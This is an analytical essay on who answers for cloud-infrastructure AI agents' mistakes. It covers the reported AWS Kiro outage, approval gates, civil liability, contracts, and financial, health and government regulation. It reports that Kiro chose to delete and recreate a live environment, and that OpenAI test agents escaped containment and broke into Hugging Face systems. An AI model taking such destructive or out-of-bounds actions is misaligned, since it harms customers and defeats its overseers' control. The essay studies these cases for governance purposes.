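The cloud industry already divides security duties between provider and customer under a "shared responsibility" model. The provider secures the cloud itself, and the customer secures what it puts there (SiliconANGLE, *Beyond shared responsibility*, 2026). For example, the provider guards the buildings and maintains the underlying machines, and the customer decides who may open its databases. Early customers often wrongly assumed that the provider was looking after their data.

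Under this division, the provider and the processor can both show that they met every duty on their lists, even though the mistaken routing change misdirects 200 payments a second. The provider checked that the request came from a valid identity with permission to alter routes. The processor protected that identity from intruders and gave it suitable permissions. Neither list includes choosing the right command. Nobody needed to list that duty when the customer's own staff chose every command, but an agent's choice depends on a model that one company trained, a program that another company may have written, and permissions that the customer granted.

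A provider will probably argue that any command sent under a customer's role is the customer's command. Customers should assume this is the default unless they have agreed otherwise in a contract. The default is reasonable when the customer built the agent, but less so when the provider sold it, selected its model and decides when to update it. In that case, the customer bears the consequences of choices that the provider was better placed to improve.

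SiliconANGLE's analysts want the industry to agree on what each party may do, who can halt an agent, who keeps evidence of its actions and who covers the losses. The list is useful but omits who must explain an agent's decision to the people it harmed, a role that operators can assign without waiting for the industry to agree.

### The Cost Explorer outage

Who is responsible for an agent's actions depends on what a company means by responsibility, as a dispute at Amazon shows. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had played a part in at least two AWS outages. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro, AWS's coding tool, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to fix the system by "delet[ing]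 and recreat[ing] the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also did not get a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The region was one of two in mainland China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as explaining that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called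 the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

The newspaper's second incident involved another assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Neither Amazon nor the newspaper disputes that Cost Explorer failed in one region in December, that Kiro was in use, or that the engineer's access was too broad. The duration is less certain, because Amazon calls the event brief but gives no figure. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the accounts of unnamed employees against that of the company that sells Kiro. The newspaper's most damaging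 claim, that Kiro chose to delete the environment, is probably true, because Amazon's published statement contests the story in detail but doesn't address that claim.

### Whether "user error" rules out "agent error"

If the newspaper's account is right, the outage happened because the engineer's role was broad enough to let Kiro delete the environment, and Kiro did so instead of choosing a smaller repair. Either a narrower role or a smaller repair would have prevented the outage that day, so identifying one cause doesn't rule out the other.

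Suppose, for illustration, that one role in 20 has overly broad permissions, and that an agent working under such a role makes a destructive choice once in 1,000 tasks. Damage then occurs once in 20,000 tasks. Correcting nine out of ten of the faulty roles would reduce that to once in 200,000, as would using an agent that makes destructive choices a tenth as often. A company can improve its roles, its agent, or both, and it will learn less from an incident if it records only the role's permissions or only the agent's choice.

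Amazon is right that a person with the same access could also have deleted the environment. Ordinary software can cause outages too, as it did two months earlier, when a bug in AWS's automation software caused a 15-hour outage with far wider effects. But agents might still make such mistakes more often. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, a claim that would be more persuasive if it had published the numbers.

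"User error" also doesn't specify who the user is. It could mean the engineer who started Kiro, whoever configured the role, or the managers who let production changes go ahead without a second approval. Those managers also had other priorities. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder comments that this fits poorly with blaming the user. The change shows that AWS, unlike the engineer, had the power to require peer review before December. It isn't an admission that Kiro was at fault, since a careful company might add a second check after anyone's mistake.

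Blaming the agent can hide the organisation's role just as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had instructed the agents to attempt advanced attacks, had made them less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. Calling the model "rogue" implies that the remedy is a better-behaved model. A fuller account would also explain why success in a test gave agents access to another company's servers.

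### When the nearest person takes the blame

The engineer closest to a failure is easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

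Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. The operators wrongly concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, and managers had kept the reactor running even though the same pipe had caused trouble for weeks.

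A smaller case came in March 2026, when Amazon's online shop had four serious incidents in a week, one lasting six hours. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It again described the cause as user error, but added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the planned staff discussion. By Amazon's own account, the engineer's error was to trust a tool that the company supplied and an outdated page that it kept.

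Approval gates can create the same problem at a bank or hospital. Suppose the payment processor wakes an engineer at 03:00 with a one-line proposal to move traffic to another site while thousands of payments are failing. The proposal doesn't mention that the other site is nearly full. The engineer has a minute to decide and will have to explain any delay. If the change goes wrong, the log will show that the engineer approved it.

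If that engineer had enough time, the relevant facts, and the freedom to say no, but approved the change without reading it, they are at fault, and Elish's concept shouldn't be used to excuse them. If any of those three conditions was missing, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the approval gate.

### Many hands and one owner

A group can also cause harm for which nobody can reasonably hold any one member responsible. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses its title phrase for this gap in the distribution of responsibility. An agent's mistake can easily fit this description. When the payments failed, everyone involved had done something defensible: the model developer never saw the processor's network, the vendor's program ran as designed, an administrator copied the permissions from a template, and the engineer approved a plausible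 proposal.

Some philosophers think that AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap, because nobody controls or foresees what a learning system will do. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that this gap is really either the problem of many hands or a problem of group responsibility. Kiener argues that everyone who helped to cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it must answer for it. On this view there are too many responsible people rather than too few, and the difficulty is deciding what to do with them all.

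An operator doesn't have to settle this debate, because a named owner helps in either case. The owner answers for the agent's actions when nobody else would, and when many people should answer, a harmed customer knows whom to ask first. The accountable owner should be one person, with a named deputy for nights and holidays, because a committee would again divide responsibility among many people.

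Naming an owner for an agent achieves little unless that person can narrow the agent's permissions, require approval for an action, see the agent's records and stop it at any hour without asking anyone. An owner without these powers, however senior, is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. The operator can check by running a drill in which the owner has to stop the agent during a busy afternoon. If the owner first has to phone several people and fill in a form, someone else holds the power to stop the agent.

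Even a powerful owner leaves part of the gap open. The processor's head of operations can't retrain the model, and may not know that the vendor replaced it last night. Naming one person may also tempt everyone else to stop paying attention. The operator should therefore write a responsibility table with a row for each decision, so that the other duties keep their names too. Part of the processor's table might look like this (the roles are invented, and a real table would give people's names):

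| Decision | Does it | Answers for it | Bears the loss if it is wrong | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent perform a new action | Platform engineer | Head of operations | Processor | Head of security |
| Move to a new model version | Vendor | Vendor for the change, head of operations for accepting it | Vendor up to its contract limit, then processor | Head of operations, if the contract allows a delay |
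| Approve a routing change | On-call engineer | Head of operations for the procedure, engineer for the check | Processor | On-call engineer or duty manager |
| Restart the agent after an emergency stop | Platform engineer | Head of operations | Processor | Head of security |

The last column needs the most care. If it is blank, or lists someone who is asleep when the agent acts, no one controls that decision. In finance and some other sectors, regulators also place personal duties on senior managers, which may determine who must be the owner.

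### Who pays under civil law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and whose authorized actions bind the principal. Software isn't a legal person, so an AI agent that manages infrastructure isn't an agent in this sense and can't be sued. People it harms have to claim against the firms involved in building or running it.

When Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline responsible, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A small tribunal's decision about a false statement doesn't settle the law on an agent's destructive command. But a firm that is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers will find it hard to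 deny responsibility for a command its agent sent using permissions the firm had granted.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording covers the model developer, the vendor and the deploying organisation. The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 316, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

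The claimant still has to prove the case against each defendant under ordinary rules such as negligence, which makes people liable for injuries caused by their lack of reasonable care. Defendants may argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that another party was at fault.

Foreseeability will probably be the hardest of these to apply. A firm that can't argue that the agent acted by itself may argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is nearly the same argument. The claimant's best reply is that the kind of harm was foreseeable even if the exact command was not. A firm that lets an agent delete storage can foresee that it may delete the wrong storage. The processor's own risk assessment, which rated deletion as a permanent loss, would help to prove this. Baker Botts sensibly advises firms to keep records of testing, monitoring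 and human oversight as evidence of reasonable care, but if a firm records a danger and then ignores it, those records will support the claimant's case.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it counts software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (Some summaries give 9 December, because the EU corrected the date in May 2026.) The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So do firms that develop a product for their own use, which may include a hospital that builds its own agent, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

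A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The introductory notes to the European Union's directive state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect was introduced later by a software update under its control. Claimants normally have to prove the defect and that it caused the damage, but a court must presume either or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

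These are strong rights, but they cover few of the losses that a cloud failure causes. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used solely for work, data used for professional purposes, and financial loss that doesn't result from damage it does cover. If the processor's agent deleted the processor's settlement records, neither the processor nor a shop that lost a day's sales could claim anything under the directive.

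The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that software sold purely between businesses falls largely outside the regime. That is right for the processor but not entirely for hospitals. A patient whose condition worsens because an agent disabled the hospital's records is an injured natural person, even though one business sold the agent to another. The patient would still need to link the injury to a defect in the agent, and the hospital's lack of paper records might be an equally important cause. But under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.

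The directive depends on national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a note by the law firm Matheson dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had not yet published a draft, five days before the deadline. Each country's ordinary law still governs losses outside the directive. A proposed directive on AI liability would have helped to fill this gap, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In the UK, the Law Commission has also proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

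### What the contract should say

Since product law excludes most business losses, the contract between the operator and the vendor will usually decide who bears them. The contract should make the vendor pay if the agent does something that its limits or approval gate should have blocked, because the vendor's control has failed. If the agent instead makes a bad choice among the actions it was allowed to take, more of the loss should fall on the operator, which chose to allow them. Without this distinction, the parties will repeat Amazon's argument about user error in court, each citing only the other's part in the failure.

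The contract needs a separate clause on model updates, because the vendor usually decides when they happen. The vendor should have to announce each new version and give the operator time to rehearse with it, or accept the loss from errors that the old version didn't make. Matheson advises makers of medicines and medical devices to establish who can change each safety-critical part of a product, who reviews its performance and who decides when to repair it. It also advises them to secure rights to the information needed for an investigation. This advice suits infrastructure agents well. The contract should also name a person at the vendor who can act on an emergency at any hour.

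Operators should then compare the vendor's maximum payment with their own worst-case loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the processor pays $20,000 a month for its agent and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, or $240,000. If a wrong routing change costs $400,000, the processor loses $160,000 even if the vendor accepts all the blame. If a wrong deletion costs $5 million, the processor must cover $4.76 million after the vendor's payment, with only $3 million in cash and credit. To survive, it would need a liability limit of at least $2 million, and the vendor would have to pay before the banks demanded their money.

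Contracts can't remove every claim. Under the European directive, a manufacturer can't use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person, though a company that has compensated someone may seek repayment from others that share the liability. California's law likewise applies regardless of what the vendor told the operator about how the model works. Baker Botts notes that a deploying firm can't blame the AI's autonomy even if it had little insight into the model, which makes the vendor's promise to cover such claims more valuable than it used to be. But a small vendor may be unable to pay if its faulty update has just hit all its customers at once.

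## Legal duties in finance, health care and government

Companies can agree by contract which of them pays for an agent's mistake, but a bank or hospital still owes its regulator the same duties. Before such an organisation hands part of its cloud operations to an agent, it needs to know who remains responsible after the outsourcing, what controls the law requires on changes to its systems, and whether a regulator can also act against the cloud provider. Most of the rules predate infrastructure agents and don't mention them, so the organisation has to work out how duties written with engineers in mind apply to a program that picks its own commands.

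### The EU's rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial businesses in the EU. Under the act, a firm that buys information and communication technology (ICT) services remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. The firm's management body, normally its board, has ultimate responsibility for ICT risk, and its members must maintain enough knowledge to assess that risk themselves.

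One technology supplier argued that it already had security duties under another EU law, and questioned whether it had to accept the contract terms that DORA prescribes. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, answered that financial firms can't delegate their responsibility under DORA.

An agent that a vendor runs as an online service is almost certainly an ICT service. The firm must list the contract in a register that its regulator can inspect. If the agent supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments, the firm must also tell the regulator about the planned contract. That contract must give the firm audit rights, require the vendor to report developments that could materially affect the service, and provide for an orderly exit. The firm must be able to stop using the agent without disrupting its business, which will be difficult if its engineers have forgotten how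 to repair the system by hand.

DORA is strictest about changes. Firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to an ICT system in a controlled way. The European Commission's technical standards under the act, also on EUR-Lex, require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. An agent in Microsoft's Autonomous mode both requests and implements a change, with no separate approval at the time.

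The firm's best argument is that an independent team approved the action in advance. If that team has approved "restart one server, at most three in ten minutes", the approval is independent of the agent even though nobody reviews each restart. The standards don't expressly require a person to approve every command. But the argument gets weaker as the approved category gets broader, because the firm must also test changes. It can easily test a playbook beforehand, but not a command that the agent composes during an incident.

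A second agent is a less convincing approver. If the same team runs both agents on the same model, they would be hard to describe as independent functions.

The standards allow firms to assess and approve urgent changes after making them, but firms need procedures with adequate safeguards for such changes. The table applies these rules to the invented payment processor, assuming that it holds an EU licence. This is an interpretation of the standards, and a regulator might disagree.

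| Event | Likely status | What the processor should have |
|---|---|---|
| Agent restarts a server without altering its settings | Possibly not a change at all | A record, and advance approval of the action and its cap |
| Agent proposes a planned routing change | Ordinary change | Testing, and independent approval before it runs |
| Agent moves traffic from a failed site to one with confirmed spare capacity | Emergency change | Safeguards set in advance, then review and approval afterwards |
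| Vendor replaces the agent's model | Change to software that the processor relies on | Notice from the vendor, and a rehearsal before use |

The emergency procedure could easily become the normal one. Agents mainly work on incidents, and an engineer under pressure can describe nearly any incident as an emergency. The processor should define emergencies by measurable conditions, such as a failure rate above 10%, and count how often the agent uses the procedure. If most of the agent's changes go through as emergencies, the processor has in effect stopped requiring prior approval.

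DORA adjusts its requirements to a firm's size and risk, so small firms have lighter duties. Some small payment firms follow a simplified set of rules. Small firms are still responsible for their suppliers.

### How far EU supervisors can reach a cloud provider

Third parties caused a third of the ICT failures covered by the first annual report under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). A bank has little influence over a company the size of Microsoft, so DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee technology providers that are critical to the financial sector.

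The three European financial supervisors, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designated the first critical technology providers in November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they used financial firms' registers to see which firms depended on which providers, assessed how hard each provider would be to replace, and then let the providers respond. By July 2026 the list had 19 providers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. None of them is a specialist developer of AI models. They include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

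Each provider has one of the supervisors as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to how the provider rolls out updates. A recommendation could therefore cover how AWS or Microsoft introduces new versions of its infrastructure agent to banks.

If a provider refuses to hand over information, admit inspectors or report on what it has done about a recommendation, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. Over six months, the penalties can total at most about 1.8 days' turnover. For a hypothetical provider with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million in total.

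DORA sets no such penalty for rejecting the recommendation itself. Under Article 42, the provider may explain why it won't comply, and the overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service, but moving hundreds of banks off a major cloud could cause more disruption than the risk the authorities wanted to remove.

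Oversight is weaker still when the provider is based outside the EU. Financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. But the overseers can inspect the parent company's premises abroad only if the provider consents and the foreign authority does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts within the industry about this reach. The European authorities also have only about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per provider, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, although staff from national authorities join the examination teams.

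### The UK's critical third parties and senior managers

Britain has a similar system for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* lists the first four, all designated on 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Oversight covers only the services the financial system depends on, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

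The four must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that financial firms already follow. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* reports that they must also run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regulators' detailed rules include change management, so a provider that lets its own agents alter these services must be able to show how it controls those agents. The power failure at Google's London data centre came three months after the designations, and the regulators' handling of it will be the first good evidence of how they use their powers.

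British rules for the firms themselves focus more on results than on the steps they take. A firm has to identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable, and stay within that limit even in severe but plausible scenarios. If the invented processor set its limit at two hours, a well-tested agent that shortens outages might help it comply, but one that turned even a single ten-minute fault into a three-hour outage would put it in breach.

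The UK also places duties on individuals. Under the senior managers regime, banks, insurers and many investment firms must state in writing which senior manager is responsible for each main area. At larger firms, the chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager, but it must show that he or she failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

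In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system in 2018 that left many customers unable to use their accounts. A company in the same group as TSB had managed the move, and the PRA found that Abarca hadn't done enough to check that this supplier was ready. An executive who approves an agent because the vendor calls it safe could face the same criticism. Whether the approval was reasonable will depend on what the executive asked beforehand, such as how the vendor tested the agent and what happens when the model changes.

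The regime works against the moral crumple zone by directing the regulator's attention to the executive who set up the approval gate instead of the engineer who pressed "approve" at 03:00. However, it has not covered firms licensed only to provide payment services, so the processor's head of operations would have no such personal duty even if the firm handled more payments than a small bank.

### Hospitals' records and patients' safety

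In American health care, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. Because the rule covers availability, an agent that deletes patients' records or makes them unreachable may cause a violation even if no outsider sees them.

A hospital may let a cloud company hold its records only under a contract called a business associate agreement. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces this rule, said in 2016 guidance that it applies even if the company stores only encrypted data and has no key. That same year, Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million in a case that was partly about storing patients' data on a cloud service without such an agreement. The hospital remains responsible for its own compliance, and the cloud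 company also has direct legal duties.

Agents can extend this chain of contracts without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital's agent reads an error log to diagnose a fault, and the log contains patients' names. The agent's vendor has received health information, and so has the model developer if the vendor passes on the text. Each may need an agreement with the party that sent it the data. The hospital could reduce the need for these agreements by removing names from logs before the agent reads them.

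HIPAA is much less specific than DORA about changes. It does not require one team to approve what another requests. A hospital must analyse its risks, reassess its security when its operations change, give each user a unique identity, record activity in its systems, and plan for backups and emergencies. Giving an agent write access is clearly an operational change that calls for a new assessment. But the hospital decides whether the agent's later commands need approval, and it must choose measures that are "reasonable and appropriate".

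In January 2025 the department proposed a more demanding version that would require an inventory of technology, a map of how health information moves through the network, and procedures to restore critical systems within 72 hours. An agent that can create and connect resources could make an annual inventory out of date within days. Hospitals should check whether the proposal has become final before relying on the older text.

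The US Department of Health and Human Services can investigate and fine a cloud company that handles health information, whatever its size, without first designating it as critical. But the department's Office for Civil Rights mostly acts on complaints and reported breaches. It doesn't examine a cloud provider's resilience in advance, which the financial overseers are supposed to do.

In England, the National Health Service's clinical safety standards focus on how a computer fault could harm a patient. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Manufacturers and deploying organisations must each appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The safety officer must be a registered clinician trained in risk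 management. A hospital can't simply adopt the manufacturer's safety case, because it has to consider its own wards, staff and fallback procedures.

Both organisations must repeat the process when they modify the system. Suppose an agent moves a records system to cheaper storage and pages load ten seconds more slowly. An engineer may think this is harmless, but a clinical safety officer would ask whether emergency doctors will stop checking for allergies. The officer can't review dozens of changes a week, so the hospital would have to assess types of action in advance and require the officer's approval for any that could affect care.

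The standards are much less useful for services that aren't sold as clinical products. They give no regulator the power to inspect AWS or Microsoft, and a company that sells general-purpose storage doesn't normally write a safety case for it. Email is another such service, and the Microsoft 365 outage in November disrupted urgent cancer referrals. A hospital that wants to control an infrastructure agent should therefore list every service that care depends on, including those it didn't buy for clinical use.

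### Government agencies as customers

The US government controls cloud providers mainly through its power as a buyer. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services so that no agency has to start from scratch. A 2022 law lets agencies presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. The agency is still responsible, and one of its officials must accept the remaining risk in writing before the system goes into use.

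FedRAMP bases its requirements on NIST's catalogue of security controls. For moderate- and high-impact systems, these controls require organisations to review proposed changes and their effect on security, test the changes before making them, and keep records. They also call for separation of duties, which raises the same question as DORA about who approves an agent's changes. An agency should also check that the agent is part of the authorised service, because a provider may add an AI feature that the original assessment didn't cover.

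Cloud providers change their services constantly. FedRAMP used to expect them to get approval before any significant change, but in 2025 it began moving towards requiring notice instead, with more warning for the largest changes. This speeds up security fixes but gives agencies less control over when a vendor replaces the model behind an AI agent. FedRAMP's most severe penalty is to withdraw a provider's authorisation, which would shut it out of much of the federal market.

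The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is the principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health, safety or critical infrastructure. An agent's output is the principal basis for any action it takes without approval, so whether the agent is high-impact depends on what it manages. An agent that reroutes the network behind an emergency call centre would probably qualify, but one that restarts test servers wouldn't.

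For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies towards contracts in which vendors give notice before adding new AI features. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

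Australia has no government-wide authorisation for cloud services, so each agency makes its own decision. Independent assessors accredited by the Australian Signals Directorate examine the service, and an authorising officer in the agency uses their report to decide whether to accept the risk. The second version of the government's policy on responsible AI use, in force since December 2025, requires agencies to assign an accountable owner to every AI use within its scope and to keep a register of those uses. This suits infrastructure agents better than the American memorandum, which concentrates on chief AI officers and agency-wide procedures. However, an accountable owner can still miss a weakness in the cloud service that a central assessment would have caught.

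### NIS2 and the provider's own changes

The EU also has a general security law, the second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2), which covers cloud providers themselves as well as data centres, energy companies, hospitals, central government bodies and many others. Management bodies must approve and supervise their organisation's security measures, and can be liable for failures. The measures must cover access control, continuity, supply chains and the secure maintenance of systems. EIOPA confirms that DORA takes precedence for financial firms where the two laws overlap.

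NIS2 matters to the users of infrastructure agents because it regulates how the cloud provider changes its own systems. A Commission regulation of 2024 sets out the details. Cloud providers must have procedures for releases, modifications and emergency changes, document each change, and test and assess it before implementation to the extent that the risk requires. If an emergency prevents them from following the procedure, they have to record the result and explain why. A provider whose engineers let an agent delete and recreate a live system without a second approval, as Amazon's reportedly did with Kiro, would have trouble showing compliance. (That incident happened in mainland China, where the EU's rules don't apply.)

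National authorities can inspect the most important organisations, give them binding instructions and fine them. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the imaginary provider with $100 billion in revenue, 2% is $2 billion, about four times the maximum penalty under DORA. The general law therefore allows the larger fine, but enforcement depends heavily on the country where the provider has its main EU establishment, because that country's authority supervises it and many governments were late in turning the directive into national law.

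### Whether an agent is a "safety component"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended for use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres. This provision excludes most infrastructure agents because they are not safety components.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. For critical infrastructure, an introductory note to the act narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Systems used only for cyber security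 don't count.

An agent that runs a data centre's fire suppression would therefore be high-risk, and one that shuts down overheating equipment to prevent a fire probably would be too. The processor's agent restarts servers and reroutes payments to keep a service running, so it would normally not be high-risk. The processor's own systems may not be critical digital infrastructure anyway, since EU law lists finance as a separate sector.

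A hospital's agent is a harder case. If it makes patients' records unavailable, its failure can endanger health, which satisfies the second half of Article 3's definition, and a patient's lawyer would rely on that. The vendor would reply that the agent's purpose is to keep software running and that this part of the act doesn't list health care among the infrastructure sectors. The vendor has the better argument for an agent sold for ordinary cloud maintenance, but I wouldn't call the point settled, because a court can use an introductory note to interpret an article but not to replace it.

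Classification also depends on the product's intended purpose, as the vendor describes it. If a customer puts a general maintenance agent in charge of fire suppression, the customer can become the "provider" under the act and take on the manufacturer's duties. Operators should record what the agent is for and block tools that would let it act beyond that purpose. They should also check its classification against the current text of the act, which the EU amended in July 2026.

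Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Stopping safely can be difficult, because an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The article doesn't require people to approve each action. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, although oversight may include built-in limits that the system can't override.

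Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system's performance. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system in their workplace. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial law, so they don't have to build a second monitoring system alongside the one for DORA.

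The AI Act's high-risk duties are not urgent for most operators. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A bank that buys an infrastructure agent now will have to comply with DORA long before the high-risk duties apply, if they ever do.

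### Whether agents need rules of their own

Britain's FCA announced in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework. There is a good case for this. DORA's duty to test and approve changes already covers an agent's commands, though its drafters probably had people and scripts in mind. A rule written now for agents built on language models may not cover whatever replaces them, just as a 2024 rule for chatbots would not have covered agents. Technology-neutral duties also stop a firm from avoiding a requirement by calling its agent a script.

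In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the FCA for practical guidance, including on what senior managers must do to meet their duties, and recommended using the critical third parties regime for AI and cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, the committee welcomed the designations in July but said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows.

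Other regulators have started to address agents without writing a separate code for them. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their decisions may be hard to trace. It treated its existing rules as applicable to them. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions that expressly include agents. The European supervisors' risk update for autumn 2026 names cyber risks from advanced AI models and dependence on technology providers outside Europe, according to *Χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

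Firms can't tell from neutral duties alone what they must do. One bank may decide that independent approval means a person must accept every command, and lose the benefit of an agent that restarts servers at night. Another may approve "all repairs" once a year and claim to meet the same requirement. Both could be sincere, and neither will find out whether it has complied until a regulator investigates an outage.

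Guidance under the existing duties could settle much of this without a new statute, and it would be easier to revise than a law. Financial regulators could state when advance approval of a type of action is enough, whether a second agent may ever give approval, and whether a new model version counts as a change that the customer must test. They could also require firms to report how many of an agent's changes went through the emergency procedure.

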